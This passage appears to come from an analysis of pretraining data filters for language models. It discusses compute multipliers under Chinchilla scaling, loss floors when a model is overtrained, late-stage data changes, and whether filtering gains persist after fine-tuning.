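A filter also saves a smaller share of total compute once inference is counted. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model needs 4 trillion unfiltered training tokens or 2 trillion filtered ones, and will process 10 trillion tokens for users. The filter halves the training compute, but total compute falls only from 3.1 × 10²³ to 2.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, a ratio of 1.4. A developer could recover some of the difference by using the filtered data to train a smaller model.

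### The multiplier at a fixed model size

For two models of the same size, the compute multiplier is the ratio of their token counts. Suppose the filtered run reaches a loss of L_method. Setting the baseline's Chinchilla formula equal to this loss and solving for D gives

D_baseline = (B / (L_method − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

where all the constants are the baseline's. The multiplier is D_baseline / D_method. The sum E + A/N^α is the baseline's floor at this size, the loss that a model with N parameters would approach with unlimited data. As L_method comes down towards the floor, the denominator approaches zero and D_baseline grows without limit. Once L_method is at or below the floor, the multiplier has no finite value.

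This can happen even if both datasets have the same irreducible loss and the filter's multiplier is constant along the compute-optimal path. The table compares two hypothetical filters, each with a compute-optimal multiplier of exactly 2, using the corrected Chinchilla constants for the baseline. The first filter makes each token worth two baseline tokens, which lowers B by 22 percent. The second lowers A and B by 11.6 percent each.

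| Filtered tokens, 7B model | Multiplier if only B falls | Multiplier if A and B fall |
|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 trillion | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 15 trillion | 2.0 | 67 |
| More than 32 trillion | 2.0 | no finite value |

These filters have the same compute-optimal multiplier, but a developer who overtrains would benefit from them by very different amounts. A filter that raises the loss floor could even come out ahead on the compute-optimal path but fall behind after long training.

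For example, the Apple study's constants for ARC-Easy on Nemotron-CC imply that a model with 6.6 billion parameters has a floor of 0.609 bits per byte on unfiltered text and 0.600 on the top 10 percent chosen by the study's own filter. The multiplier is about 20 at 38 billion filtered tokens and 60 at 152 billion, and it has no finite value beyond roughly 1.5 trillion. The 1.5 trillion figure is not very reliable, because the floors differ by 0.009, which is less than the average error of either fit (0.018 and 0.013), and the longest run for this model size stopped at 152 billion tokens.

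Measured scores support a large multiplier without relying on the floors. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion filtered tokens scored 83.4 percent on ARC-Easy, while the same model trained on 1.4 trillion unfiltered tokens scored 82.2. Their averages across ten benchmarks were 64.6 and 64.9. Interpolating between the two unfiltered runs gives a token multiplier of about 9 for the average, compared with the study's compute-optimal multiplier of 4.7. One would expect a gap in this direction if the filter lowers the floor, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two multipliers cover different ranges of scores.

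Overtraining affected the ranking of the methods less than it affected the multiplier. In the Apple study's curves for 6.6-billion-parameter models, the study's own filter outperformed DCLM-Baseline, Nemotron-CC's high-quality subset and unfiltered text at every token count.

Extrapolating such curves to production training lengths is risky. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that loss kept falling across that range. But when they fitted the Chinchilla formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of extra tokens. In the Apple grid, the 6.6-billion-parameter models were trained on at most 23 tokens per parameter, although smaller models had much higher ratios. If both datasets' curves flatten sooner than the fits predict, the multiplier could be higher or lower than estimated.

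### Changes of data late in pretraining

The experiments so far use one dataset from start to finish. Many developers instead save their best text for the end of training, when the learning rate is falling. This stage is often called annealing or midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) distinguishes midtraining from ordinary continued pretraining because midtraining keeps general text in the mixture.

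A multiplier measured at one fixed retention rate doesn't describe a recipe whose filter gets stricter as training proceeds. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a recipe, with training on 10 trillion curated tokens, then again on the best 1 trillion of them, and finally on 865 billion tokens with more long documents. Average performance on over 50 measures levelled off in the first stage, rose when the second began, and slipped slightly in the third.

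Data added late in training can also affect scores about as much as a web filter. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two versions of the final training stage for the same model, both with extra curated text. Making 7 percent of the data in one version instructions with answers added about 7 points on MMLU. In the Apple study, DCLM-Baseline led unfiltered text by 8.5 points on MMLU after 1.4 trillion tokens. If the late data cover the same things that the filter selects for, some of the filter's advantage may disappear, but the Index experiment can't test this because it didn't vary the web data.

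The benefit of high-quality text also depends on when the model sees it. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) plots a finished model's loss on each part of its training data, in the order the model processed them. When the researchers placed the same high-quality text in different tenths of training, validation loss was best when the text went where this curve was lowest. That point can come well before the end of training. The same text, added late in training, could therefore help one dataset more than another if their training schedules differ.

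### Post-training

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers and often apply reinforcement learning, which rewards correct or preferred answers. The Apple study didn't test whether its gains persist after these steps, though it cites Li and colleagues' view that such gains usually do.

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine pretraining mixtures, built from RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM together with code and reference texts. They fine-tuned all the models on the same instructions and measured accuracy on 20 benchmarks before and after. The average correlation across mixtures between accuracy before and after fine-tuning was 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with 1 billion. Under the normal approximation used earlier for small and large models, a correlation of 0.59 means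 that the better of two mixtures before fine-tuning is still better afterward about 70 percent of the time.

The correlation depended strongly on the benchmark. It averaged above 0.5 for science and common sense, but for the smaller models it was −0.31 on WinoGrande, one of the ten benchmarks behind the Apple multipliers. Noise in single benchmarks lowers such correlations, so a filter's average gain may persist better than these figures suggest. The estimates are rough because they come from only nine mixtures, which also differed in their share of code.

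Experiments with larger models provide stronger evidence that gains from pretraining data persist through later training, but for a different kind of data. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens. For all but one model, 20 percent of the data was worked answers to problems in mathematics, code and science. After the same fine-tuning, the models trained with worked answers scored 9.3 points higher on average than the one trained without them. Doubling that model's fine-tuning data still left it behind the weakest of the others. After reinforcement learning, the best model led it by about 19 points.

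These gains may overstate what a web filter would retain, because the added pretraining data closely resembled the fine-tuning data. The growth of the lead is also hard to interpret because the researchers used different benchmarks at each stage. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) offers the partial counterargument that, for some tasks, a model may not need to see the relevant data in pretraining if the later training is done well.

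A compute multiplier measured straight after pretraining can miss a benefit that appears after fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues found that adding a small set of carefully written solutions to a large, mixed collection left the pretrained model's average score unchanged, at 64.1 percent. After identical fine-tuning, the model with the extra solutions scored 51.0 and the other 46.7. A scaling-law comparison of the two pretrained models would have given a multiplier of about 1.
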